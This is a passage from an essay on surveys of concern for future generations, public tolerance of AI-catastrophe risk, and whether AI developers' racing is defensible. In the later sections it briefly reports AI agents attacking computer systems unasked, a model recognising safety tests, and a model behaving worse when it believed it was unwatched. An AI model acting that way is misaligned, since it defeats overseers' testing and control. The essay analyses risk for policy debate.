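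Dividing one chance by the other gives a rough weight. A life in 100 years has a weight of 50/58.4, or 0.86, in the first version and 36.5/50, or 0.73, in the second. That is a discount of 0.2% to 0.3% a year, less than a tenth of the rate in Cropper's survey. A life in 100,000 years still has a weight between 0.44 and 0.76, whereas a constant discount of 0.2% a year would have reduced it to practically nothing.

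Another 499 participants made the same choices, but with ten future lives at stake instead of one. If a life 100 years from now has a weight of about 0.8, a 6% chance of saving ten such lives is worth as much as a 50% chance of saving one person today. Participants wanted a 51.8% chance. Taken literally, this gives each future life a weight of less than 0.1, which implies a discount of about 2.4% a year. The number of lives probably barely affected their answers, since people can hardly think that a future life loses most of its value because nine others are at stake. If so, neither version gives a reliable weight.

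The averages also leave out many participants. To calculate them, Law et al. needed a clear point at which each person switched. When they varied the future chance in the study with single lives, only 154 of the 489 participants had a clear switching point at every distance. Someone who always chose the living person has no switching point, so the averages may make participants look more generous to future people than they were.

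In later experiments, the same researchers varied participants' certainty that an action would help the future. They conclude that doubt lowers people's concern for future generations, and is not just an excuse for a lack of concern. But doubt does not explain the whole gap between concern for future and living people, because participants wanted better odds of saving a future person than a living one even when the researchers stated the odds for both. The rest may be partly pure time preference and partly disbelief in the stated odds, since nobody can know that an action today has a 58% chance of saving someone in the distant future.

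People's reasons for discounting future lives affect how they would weigh the risk of extinction from AI. Someone who discounts those lives only because help may never reach them has no reason to discount the effects of extinction, which would certainly reach every later generation, but someone with a high pure time preference would discount those effects too.

### How concern fades with distance

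People also feel less empathy for someone who will suffer in the future than for someone suffering now. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* (Coleman and DeSteno, 2024) reports four experiments with 4,698 participants. In the first, 399 people read about Mary breaking her ankle while jogging, either now or 25 years from now. Those who read about the future accident felt less distressed, although both groups expected Mary to be in about the same amount of pain. The difference in distress was small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

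In the second experiment, 672 people read about Mary falling ill with breathing problems, either now or in the future. They rated, from 1 to 7, whether we should value people born 25 to 100 years from now equally with people alive today. The average was 3.8 among those who read about the present illness and 4.3 among those who read about the future one, so both groups were close to neutral. But when Coleman and DeSteno asked whether they would rather treat three people with a respiratory disease now or 300 people in 50 years, participants leaned towards treating the three now.

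Preferring to help three people now rather than 300 in 50 years implies a discount of more than 9.6% a year, which is hard to reconcile with valuing the two groups equally. But much of that discount could reflect doubt that the 300 would need help, since many participants may have assumed that medicine would be able to treat them by then anyway.

In the last experiment, some participants spent 30 seconds picturing the future patient's face and the sounds she made. They then felt about as much empathy as people who had read about a patient today. So at least some of the drop in empathy comes from failing to imagine later suffering, rather than from a considered belief that it matters less.

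The Swedish experiment by Agneman and colleagues used resources instead of lives. As part of a survey, 1,615 adults learned roughly how many descendants they could expect over the next 250 years, then divided a fixed amount between people living today, in 2100, in 2300 and in 2500. The shares fell with each step. A model with one extra drop between the present generation and all later ones, followed by a gradual decline, fit the shares slightly better than a constant yearly discount. This resembles Arrow's view that a generation may give its own members some priority. However, participants may have given less to later generations because they expected them to be richer, and the resources were imaginary.

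*Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies, with 3,876 Americans in total, of how people's concern changes from one generation to the next. The title refers to a Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) principle that decisions should take account of people seven generations ahead. In one study, participants rated the present generation and each of the next 50 from 0 (no moral concern) to 3 (the most), with a generation defined as everyone born within a 25-year period. Most participants gave moderate concern to about seven future generations on average, and very little to later ones.

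On a separate questionnaire, between a fifth and a quarter of participants had expressed great concern for future people, however far in the future they lived. On average, these participants kept all 50 generations above the lowest level of concern. An average for the whole public therefore combines this group, whose concern hardly fades, with a larger one whose concern fades within two centuries.

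The scale let participants care about later generations without caring less about anyone else. In another study, Law and colleagues gave participants 100 points of concern to share between the present generation and the next 100. On average, the present generation received more than half. If the points show how much each generation counts in total, all future people together count for less than the people alive today. With constant births, this implies a pure time preference above about 1.6%. Moral concern may seem unlimited when people don't have to divide it, but a decision about delaying AI requires them to.

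### Whether people find extinction uniquely bad

Saving lives in 2100 benefits people who will exist anyway, but extinction also prevents people from existing, so a survey has to ask about it separately. The British result on Parfit's two wars came from *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), which surveyed 2,507 people in all. It first asked 183 Americans whether extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. The average participant in that sample thought that reducing the risk deserved funding more than areas such as education and health care.

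They then asked other participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. Choosing the latter means treating extinction as uniquely bad.

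If only deaths among living people count, the first gap is four times as large as the second. Counting future people can reverse this. If the survivors of the smaller catastrophe restored the population at once, the second gap would be larger for anyone who gives all future people combined more weight than 4.9 billion living people, which means discounting them by less than about 2.7% a year. If the recovery were slower, the discount rate would have to be lower for the second gap to be larger.

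Schubert and colleagues also tried four changes to the question. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people. In another, it made people infertile without killing anyone. A third version reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if some people survived, and a fourth described that future as free of war, crime and sadness. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad:

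| Version | British adults | US adults | Oxford students | Supporters of work on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The reminder roughly doubled the share without giving participants any argument for valuing future people. People who doubt that the public cares about the far future often cite the first row, but Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people think first of the victims and overlook what comes afterwards. The infertility version supports this explanation in Britain, but in the US its effect was too small to rule out chance.

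The last row is harder to interpret. Unlike the other versions, its text said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture for ever. Some participants may have wanted to protect humanity's achievements, as Frick and Scheffler do, rather than the happiness of people who would never be born. Others may have accepted a description of paradise that they would not believe outside a survey. In the first American sample, people expected the future to be only slightly better than the present.

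Those participants also rated whether adding a happy person makes the world better. The average answer was 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above neutral. The answer is clearly yes under the total view and no under a strict person-affecting view, so the average participant held neither view firmly.

### What people say and what they would give up

Concern for future generations is very common when expressing it requires no actual sacrifice. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibility to future generations*, analysed surveys from 2009 to 2011 in which 109,513 people in 34 European countries were asked whether reforms for the sake of future generations were necessary "even if that means making some sacrifices now". More than 70% agreed in most countries, and a majority agreed in every country except Latvia, where 48% did. Left-wing and right-wing respondents gave nearly the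 same answers.

The statement was easy to accept because it did not say what the sacrifices were or who would make them. In surveys in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China, most people said they would accept a lower standard of living to give future people better lives, but some who said they cared about future people did not support policies to cut global warming or national debt. They may still have been sincere, because someone can care about future people and oppose a policy they think would not work.

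Coleman and DeSteno came closer to a real choice in their third experiment, in which 2,448 people decided how much of $20 to give to a charity that reduces air pollution. Half of them read that the charity helps people today, and they gave $10.50 on average. The other half read that it helps people 200 years from now, and they gave $9.89, or 6% less. This small gap doesn't necessarily show nearly equal concern, because each participant read about only one group of beneficiaries and never had to compare the two. Participants also had little at stake. The researchers carried out only five people's decisions, so promising $10 cost about two cents on average.

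Most countries, including the US, still lack comprehensive legal protection for future generations, as Law et al. (2025), in *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support*, point out. One possible reason is that people do not realise how many others share their concern. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026), in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, tested this idea with two samples of about 500 Americans, chosen to resemble the national population. One sample gave its own views, and the other guessed the average American's:

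| Question | Average answer | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| How many generations ahead does moral concern reach? | 28 | 21 |
| How many should society consider in its decisions? | 17 | 13 |
| How many should elected officials consider? | 16 | 13 |

The first gap is about 175 years. In an article for The Conversation, Law and Syropoulos argue that people who wrongly think their view is unusual are less likely to speak up for it or pressure politicians.

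People disagreed strongly, which the averages don't show. Answers to the first question could range from 0 to 50, and they varied so widely that many must have been close to one end or the other. Perhaps hardly anyone holds the average view. The wording of the questions also seems to affect the answers. In the 2025 studies, nearly identical questions about society and government produced averages of about 11 and 9 generations instead of 17 and 16.

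Law and colleagues treat the first sample's answers as the truth and the second sample's guesses as mistakes. But people may overstate their own concern in a survey because it sounds admirable. The guesses could then be closer to how much Americans really care, since people judge their neighbours' concern by what those neighbours do. Someone can also care a little about 28 generations and still put the present one first in every decision, so a longer horizon does not imply a large weight.

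### Between no weight and equal weight

The next table shows the yearly discount rate implied by each choice that can be converted into one. The last column shows how many percentage points a year's delay would have to cut the risk by to break even at that rate. If only present people count, the figure is 0.76.

| Choice | Source | Implied discount | Break-even reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people now preferred to 300 in 50 years | Coleman and DeSteno | Above 9.6% | Above 0.65 |
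| One life now equal to 45 in 100 years | Cropper and colleagues | 3.9% | 0.53 |
| One life now against ten in 100 years | Law et al. | 2.4% | 0.45 |
| Over half of 100 points for the present generation | Law and colleagues | Above 1.6% | Above 0.38 |
| One life now against one in 100 years | Law et al. | 0.2–0.3% | 0.08–0.12 |

These conversions are rough. They treat every reason for preferring the present as pure time preference, even though some of that preference comes from doubt. They also apply a single discount rate to all of history, though people's concern clearly does not fall at a constant rate. The British survey and some of Frederick's questions would add rows with no discount.

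Most people seem to give future people some weight. This holds in several countries and with very different questions, which is evidence against using the present-only count to summarize public values. It is nearly as clear that most people give future people less weight than present people when they have to choose. A discount of about 1.5% to 4% a year fits more of the evidence than either extreme. It would put the break-even reduction between 0.36 and 0.54 points, or roughly 50% to 70% of the present-only figure. If so, Bostrom is right that the public is closer to a present-only count than to the total view, at least on the timing of a launch.

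The range is a judgement, and better questions could change it a lot. Most of the detailed experiments used Americans who answer online surveys for small payments, and none asked anyone to give up much. People also gave future people more weight when they pictured a patient's suffering or remembered that humanity might have a long future, so a public that had thought about extinction for longer might do the same.

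The public may give less weight to the people affected by extinction than the table suggests. Nearly all the choices in the table concern people who will exist whatever happens, whereas most of the people extinction affects would never be born. Schubert and colleagues asked about such lives and found people close to neutral about them, but did not measure how the same participants discounted for time.

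## How much AI risk the public would accept

Someone who gives future people no weight may still refuse to risk the death of everyone now alive. Surveys of how much people value future generations therefore cannot show how much AI risk they would accept, and researchers have to ask about that separately.

### Airline safety as a standard for AI

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) polled 933 Australians in 2025. The psychologist Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 94% expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He estimates that expert forecasters put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than the risk from commercial aviation, and that AI experts put it 30,000 times higher.

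Neither Noetel's article nor the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) shows the calculation, but the figures seem to come from comparing yearly deaths. Airline accidents kill about 150 people a year. Multiplied by 4,000, that is 600,000, which fits his image of five Dreamliners crashing every day. The forecasts he cites give a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Over 75 years, 600,000 deaths a year add up to 45 million, so a catastrophe with a 2% chance would have to kill about 2.2 billion people to produce that average. If the higher ratio goes with the 12% forecast, the figure is 2.8 billion. Both ratios would then be based on a catastrophe that kills roughly 30% of humanity.

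Noetel also gives the risk of dying on a flight as one in 30 million, which is a risk per flight and can't be compared directly with a yearly risk. If AI causes 600,000 expected deaths a year among 8.2 billion people, each person's yearly risk is about one in 14,000, roughly the risk of taking 2,200 flights. For someone who flies ten times a year, AI would be about 220 times as dangerous as flying. The ratio of 4,000 applies to the average person worldwide, who flies about once every two years. AI looks far more dangerous on either basis, but the airline figure comes from accident records and the AI figure from forecasts that nobody can check.

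The 94% figure does not show that the public would limit the risk of launching superintelligence to one in 30 million. That limit would be stricter than the tolerable risk on the total view with 10<sup>16</sup> future people, if we leave out dangers other than AI. Only half of the same respondents refused a 1% risk of catastrophe, which is 300,000 times higher, in exchange for large benefits. So more than four in ten must have asked for airline safety without ruling out a 1% risk. Many probably had everyday AI products in mind, or were simply agreeing that AI should be very safe.

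### What Australians would trade for safety

The benefits offered were a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. Suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone and that people would live 40 more years on average without the launch. A 1% risk then takes about seven months off each person's expected life, in return for 20 extra years. In Bostrom's simplest model, people choosing between this launch and no launch should accept a risk of up to 33%. With his usual setting for risk aversion, they should still accept up to 26%. Anyone who refused a 1% risk purely because of risk aversion would also have to refuse a 2% chance of death to double their remaining years.

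Respondents may have imagined a catastrophe smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, counts a million deaths as a catastrophe, and the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing one between 2025 and 2030. Anyone who refused a 1% chance of a million deaths in return for 20 more years of life for everyone would be even more cautious than someone who refused a 1% chance of extinction for the same benefit.

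According to Noetel, 80% of SARA respondents would support a ten-year delay to advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. At current death rates, about 7.6% of people alive today would die during those ten years. Counting only people alive today, a cut of 4.5 percentage points is too small to justify the delay if AI would have prevented all these deaths, but it is large enough if AI would add only 20 years to each life.

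A majority also supported delays of 50 years, which is harder to explain. About half of the people alive today would die in that time. If the delay again cuts the risk by 4.5 points, it benefits people alive today only if AI would add about four years or less to each life. Supporters may have cared about later generations, expected little from AI, or not thought about who would die in the meantime.

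### American polls on slowing AI

In September 2026, several polls asked Americans how fast AI should develop. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports a poll that the research company Public First ran for Politico. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports one by the AP-NORC Center. The other two polls in the table are by the Quinnipiac University Poll (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and the communications firm Bryson Gillette (reported in Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

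| Source | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Express Tribune | 2,064 adults | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue for the benefits? | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
| Labow | 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing in the US? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults | What should AI companies do? (four options) | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
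| Mousicos | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything? | Oppose 58% |

Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports the largest majority for a ban, in support of a bill that would pause AI development and prohibit superintelligence. Most people seem to want something milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, and 9% opposed this.

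None of these questions had respondents weigh a stated chance of catastrophe against longer life or greater wealth. Only the Australian question comes close to the choice in Bostrom's and Jones's models. Because the questions don't state a risk, support for a pause may reflect what people believe about AI more than whom they care about. In the Politico poll, 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, waiting is better when the risk is above 7.6%, even counting only people alive today. People who think the risk is much higher than that therefore have a selfish reason to support a pause.

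### How much people want longer lives

The case for developing AI quickly that counts only people alive today depends on those people wanting much longer lives. In 2013, the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults whether they would choose treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. *Living to 120 and Beyond* reports that 56% said no and 38% said yes, though 68% thought most other people would say yes. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years.

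Someone who wants to live to 90 would place no value on most of the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model, but an average can hide how many people feel this way. Suppose that 38% of people would value all 1,400 years and everyone else would value only 20 extra years. The average is then about 570 years, and the risk limit for launching now rather than never is 93%. For most people the limit is only about 33%, so adding up life-years sets a limit for everyone that mainly reflects the minority with the most to gain.

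The Pew survey is old, and it asked about a treatment that nobody could buy. Some respondents may have pictured decades of frailty, which Bostrom expects AI to prevent. People may also change their minds as death approaches. The hospital patients in Tsevat's study would give up hardly any time for better health. The survey is weak evidence that people would refuse extra years if offered them, but it does show that modellers cannot take for granted how much people want centuries more of life.

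### Caution without longtermism

The public could want more caution than counting only present people would justify, even if they care little about the far future. One possible reason is doubt about AI's benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the AI researchers they surveyed with respondents to a 2023 survey by the UK's statistics office. Among the public, 36% did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers. Only 57% of the public thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 87% of researchers.

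The public and the researchers agreed more about harms than about benefits. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime, so the public seems to differ mainly in expecting fewer benefits. The comparison is rough because the researchers worked in 92 countries and answered a year after the public did, but the researchers based in the UK gave similar answers to the rest.

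AI researchers know more about the technology than the public does, but they may also judge it too favorably. Three quarters of those surveyed said their jobs mostly involve AI, which gives them a stake in its success.

People who expect few benefits from AI because they doubt it will become very capable should also fear superintelligence less. But many Americans who doubt the benefits still take the danger seriously. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

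Doubt about benefits explains support for delays better than it explains refusing a 1% risk. For people with 40 years left to live, a 1% risk of death is too high only if a successful launch would add less than five months to the average life. The promised gain in the SARA question was 20 years, so respondents who refused the risk only because they doubted the benefits would have had to discount almost all of that gain.

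Another possible reason is that people object more to risks that others impose on them. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater in activities they choose, such as skiing, than in activities they have little choice about. The psychologist Paul Slovic later stressed that dread and a lack of control also affect how people judge a risk. Dividing Bostrom's limit of one third by 1,000 gives about 0.03%, so a factor that large would easily explain why people refuse a 1% risk. But Starr derived his factor from familiar hazards, and nobody knows whether it applies to extinction.

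In the Bryson Gillette survey, 61% of American respondents thought that humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half say the same of promoting innovation. A life-year count leaves out this concern about control, because a death caused by a company's launch counts the same as any other. Whether a launch also wrongs people who never agreed to it is a separate moral question.

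Parents can also have reason to favour waiting for their children's sake, even if they don't care about people not yet born, because the young lose little from a short delay. Bostrom thinks children's concern for their parents roughly cancels this out, but many parents would give up more for their children than they would want their children to give up for them.

Some people also want humanity to continue, as Scheffler's asteroid example suggests. This wish doesn't have to be especially strong to outweigh 20 extra years of life. To refuse a 1% risk in the SARA trade, a person would have to value humanity's survival at about 1,900 years of their own life, which amounts to being willing to give up their remaining 40 years for a 2% chance of preventing extinction. Someone could feel this way without caring how many people live in the future or how long humanity lasts.

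Finally, people may not trust the companies that would take the risk. Only 23% of Australians trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports similar hostility in Britain. People who distrust a company may assume that its system is more dangerous than it admits, or that its owners will keep most of the benefits.

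However, about half of the Americans in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. People don't have much faith in the governments that would have to enforce a delay. Labow found that 39% of Americans trust neither main party to handle AI well, and 74% of Australians worried more that their government would regulate AI too little than too much.

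None of these surveys separates the possible reasons for caution. People might stop doubting the benefits and distrusting AI companies if those companies proved themselves, for example by curing major diseases with safer systems. But people would still want humanity to continue, and would still object to some extent to having risks imposed on them.

### How much the wording matters

Estimates of how many people fear extinction from AI vary widely with the question asked. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found that 25% think AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years. In the first SARA survey, described in *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, about a third thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years. The Politico poll, which set no date, found that 63% of Americans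 saw at least a moderate risk. The surveys also differ in country and year, but choosing the question would be enough to get a high or low number.

The same problem affects questions about benefits. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of Australians said that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, up from 52% in 2024. Yet the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that only 46% thought so, even though the group campaigns for stronger rules. Lowy offered two answers, which may have pushed undecided people towards one side. The choice of answers probably also affects support for a pause. Almost half of Americans chose a pause when the only alternative was to continue, but only 30% chose to stop when slowing down was also an option.

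Recent news may have made respondents more pessimistic. The American polls followed warnings about AI agents acting on their own and calls from several AI leaders to slow down. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after similar warnings. Still, the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their lives hardly changed between March and September, so the news does not explain all the pessimism.

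Most people have also had little reason to think carefully about superintelligence. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a survey of 1,502 registered voters. Half of respondents thought AI was moving too fast, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. The sponsor was a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had campaigned against, so it had no obvious reason to make AI look unimportant. People who rank AI last may agree to a pause easily because they do not expect to lose anything by it.

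The polls are good evidence that most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly, because different pollsters found this with different wordings. But the polls don't show whether people would accept a 1% risk or any other specific figure. A better survey would state the chance of catastrophe, the number of deaths, the extra years of life and the length of the delay, and vary each separately. It could also compare a catastrophe that kills everyone with one that kills the same number of people but leaves survivors somewhere to rebuild. If people accepted much more risk in the second case, their caution would come partly from concern for humanity's future as well as for their own lives.

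## Judging what AI developers do

The heads of the leading AI companies have said publicly that what they are building could end in disaster. They have also said what good they expect from it and who would benefit, so their conduct can be judged by their own estimates as well as by other people's.

### What developers say

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of these companies. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. This progress might eliminate most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan to 150. After that, medicine might keep improving fast enough for most people alive today to live as long as they want, though he says biology may not allow this. He also hopes that his friends' children will grow up to think of disease as we think of scurvy. These benefits would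 go mainly to people alive today, as they do in Bostrom's models.

It is less clear how much later generations count in developers' reasoning. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei compares humanity to an adolescent who must survive new powers to grow up. Someone who dies at 15 loses mainly the years still to come, so the comparison suggests that humanity's future matters, but not how much. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity, and OpenAI grew out of a similar ideal combined with distrust of DeepMind. These aims are just as hard to interpret, because "all humanity" may or may not include people not yet born.

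Developers' estimates of the risk are vague too. Häggström reports that in 2023 Amodei put the risk at 10% to 25%, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, Royle (2026) quotes Amodei's 25% as the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters short of extinction. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Royle that the chance of extinction is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess.

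In January 2026, Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down. By then, AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He now thinks that an extra year or two of safety work, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. Leaders of other large AI companies joined his call within days (Gibson, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, 2026).

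### Whether racing ahead is defensible

A company races ahead if it launches each system as soon as it can. The table shows how long it should wait instead, on the same assumptions as before (safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction):

| Weight on future people | 1% risk now | 5% risk now | 20% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|
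| None (present-only count) | No wait | No wait | 8 years |
| Moderate (discounted at 1.5%) | No wait | Under a year | 14 years |
| Equal (10<sup>16</sup> people) | Close call | 15 years | 28 years |

If the risk is 20%, racing is wrong no matter how much future people count. If it is 5%, whether racing is wrong depends on how much they count. If it is 1%, racing is roughly acceptable even if they count as much as people alive today, provided that the estimate is reliable.

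Amodei's figure of 25% implies a wait of about ten years even if only people alive today count. If only half the outcomes he has in mind are existential catastrophes, the risk is 12.5% and the wait is three and a half years. Anyone who accepts that estimate therefore has reason to want a slowdown longer than the year or two he mentions, even if they don't care about future people.

Faster safety progress would reduce the disagreement between the views. If a two-year delay halved the risk, it would be worthwhile at any starting risk above 3.4% if only present people count, 1.9% if future people get the moderate weight, and 0.4% if they get equal weight. At a starting risk of 5%, every view in the table would then favor the delay, so a developer who expects a delay to be this effective can't justify racing at that risk by saying that future people don't count.

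### Conduct that is wrong at any weight

Much safety work costs money but does not delay development. Suppose a $1 billion testing programme, run alongside development, would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. It would save an expected 820,000 lives among people alive today, at about $1,200 each, which is less than a third of what it costs to save a life with bednets. A company that could afford the programme but skipped it would be failing people alive today as well as future people.

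Short delays to fix known faults are also easy to justify. If only people alive today count, a month's delay has to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 0.07 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is about one seventieth of a 5% risk. Engineers in many industries already follow the principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable, which requires such fixes even when the remaining risk is acceptable.

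Hiding bad test results is wrong because nobody can choose a sensible launch date from a false risk estimate, and people who are old or ill would be exposed to the hidden danger along with everyone else. Amodei points out that when one company publishes a problem with its systems, other companies can look for the same problem in theirs. Hiding a problem therefore makes other companies' systems more dangerous too.

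### Refusing a long pause

The weight given to future people matters much more for a very long pause. Suppose launching superintelligence today has a 20% chance of ending humanity, and a 50-year pause would remove all of that risk. About half of the people alive today would die during the pause, and other dangers would have about a 5% chance of ending humanity. A launch now gives a person alive today an 80% chance of living to benefit from superintelligence, while the pause gives them less than 50%. The chance that humanity survives for later generations to benefit is 80% with a launch now and 95% with the pause.

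A developer should refuse this 50-year pause if only people alive today count, and accept it if future people count equally. Discounting future people by 1.5% a year slightly favors launching, while discounting them by 0.5% slightly favors the pause. Refusing the pause is therefore weaker evidence of recklessness than refusing two years of productive safety work.

### How much risk anyone may take

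Some objections to AI developers don't require a view on future people. The taxi passengers in Häggström's analogy don't need to consider later generations to refuse a risky jump that would save them five minutes. Because AI offers far more than five minutes, he also asks how much risk would be acceptable in return for its benefits.

Häggström discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest extinction risk that someone would accept from AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, partly because humanity faces many other dangers and AI might protect us from them. Häggström declines to give his own figure, but says it is far below the current risk, which he judges to be in double digits.

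A 2% limit could apply to each new model or to AI development as a whole. If each model may carry a 2% risk, humanity is more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each one could carry only about 0.06%. The second reading is closer to what Aaronson meant, since his limit applies to continued AI development as a whole. The first calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If all 35 systems depend on the same safety method, most of the danger may be that the method doesn't work at all, and the total risk could be well below 50%. Even so, a company can't judge each launch without counting the risk already taken in earlier ones.

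Scientists in other fields have set much stricter limits. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* collects several of them. The last column shows how many deaths each limit would allow on average, if the project threatened the 8.2 billion people alive today:

| Who set the limit | Project | Highest acceptable risk of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
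| Arthur Compton, reportedly | First atomic test, 1945 | 3 in a million | 25,000 |
| Physicists at CERN | Particle collider, 1999 | 2 in 100 million | 160 |
| Adrian Kent, leaving out future lives | The same collider | 1 in a quadrillion a year | 0.000008 a year |
| Adrian Kent, including future lives | The same collider | 1 in 10 billion trillion a year | Almost none |
| Scott Aaronson | Advanced AI | 2 in 100 | 160 million |

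Compton led one of the laboratories that developed the atomic bomb. Some of his colleagues feared that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The writer Pearl Buck recalled in 1959 that Compton had told her he would have stopped if the chance of this had been above roughly three in a million. Compton never disputed her account, but the physicist Hans Bethe, who also worked on the bomb, later said that ignition was impossible and that there was never any such probability.

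If Buck's account is accurate, Compton's limit was almost 7,000 times stricter than Aaronson's, even though he was working during a war. He told her that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Germany had surrendered by the time of the test in July 1945.

The strictest limit isn't automatically the right one for AI, because the benefits were different in each case. A particle collider offers knowledge, whereas AI might save millions of lives a year. Hardly any useful technology could meet even Kent's looser limit, which would allow one expected death every 120,000 years. But his two figures show how much future people can matter, since including them makes the limit ten million times stricter.

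The atomic scientists also understood the physics well enough to calculate that ignition was very unlikely. Nobody can yet make such a calculation for an AI catastrophe. Häggström nevertheless sees a resemblance between how the physicists and OpenAI proceeded. Both projects went ahead, although the physicists' report on ignition ended by calling further work "highly desirable" and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 called for more research into whether AI could copy itself and gather resources.

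He concludes that developers must show that the risk is small before they launch, and that their current tests can't show this. Testers can't try every situation that a system will meet, and a system that recognises a test may behave well only until the test is over. Testing is itself risky, because the system might manipulate the testers. Amodei concedes part of this. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its safety tests as tests, and a model behaved worse when researchers altered it to believe that nobody was testing it. He hopes that looking inside the models will reveal what such tests miss.

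A duty to prove safety can also be too strict. If no possible evidence would satisfy it, it amounts to a permanent ban, and whether that is justified depends on how much weight future people are given. But a developer who thinks the risk is 10% or more is far from meeting any of the limits in the table.

### Who has agreed to the risk

In Bostrom's surgery comparison, the patient decides whether to have a dangerous operation, and the doctor must normally get her informed consent. An AI company that launches a dangerous system makes that kind of decision for everyone.

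Häggström explains why the medical rule doesn't work for large projects. If each of 8.2 billion people had a veto, one refusal could stop any project that affected everyone. Even a smaller project, such as an airport or a dam, would need everyone living nearby to agree. The technical progress that has made the world richer would have stopped. But without a veto, some people bear the risk against their will. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that this should not be called informed consent, because individuals have lost the right to opt out.

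Häggström instead asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In 2025 he thought neither condition held. The Democrats, who stress the need to regulate AI, won control of Congress in the American midterm elections of November 2026, but polls suggest most voters cared more about other issues. A national election also cannot show whether people in other countries consent. In a later article, Häggström says a developer should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

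Even if 60% of humanity voted for a launch, about 3.3 billion people would face a risk of death that they had not accepted. They would share the benefits of success, which makes the vote fairer than one that sacrifices a minority for the majority's gain. Democracies also impose small risks, such as those from traffic and power stations, on people who object. But it is much less clear that a majority may impose a 5% risk of death on everyone else.

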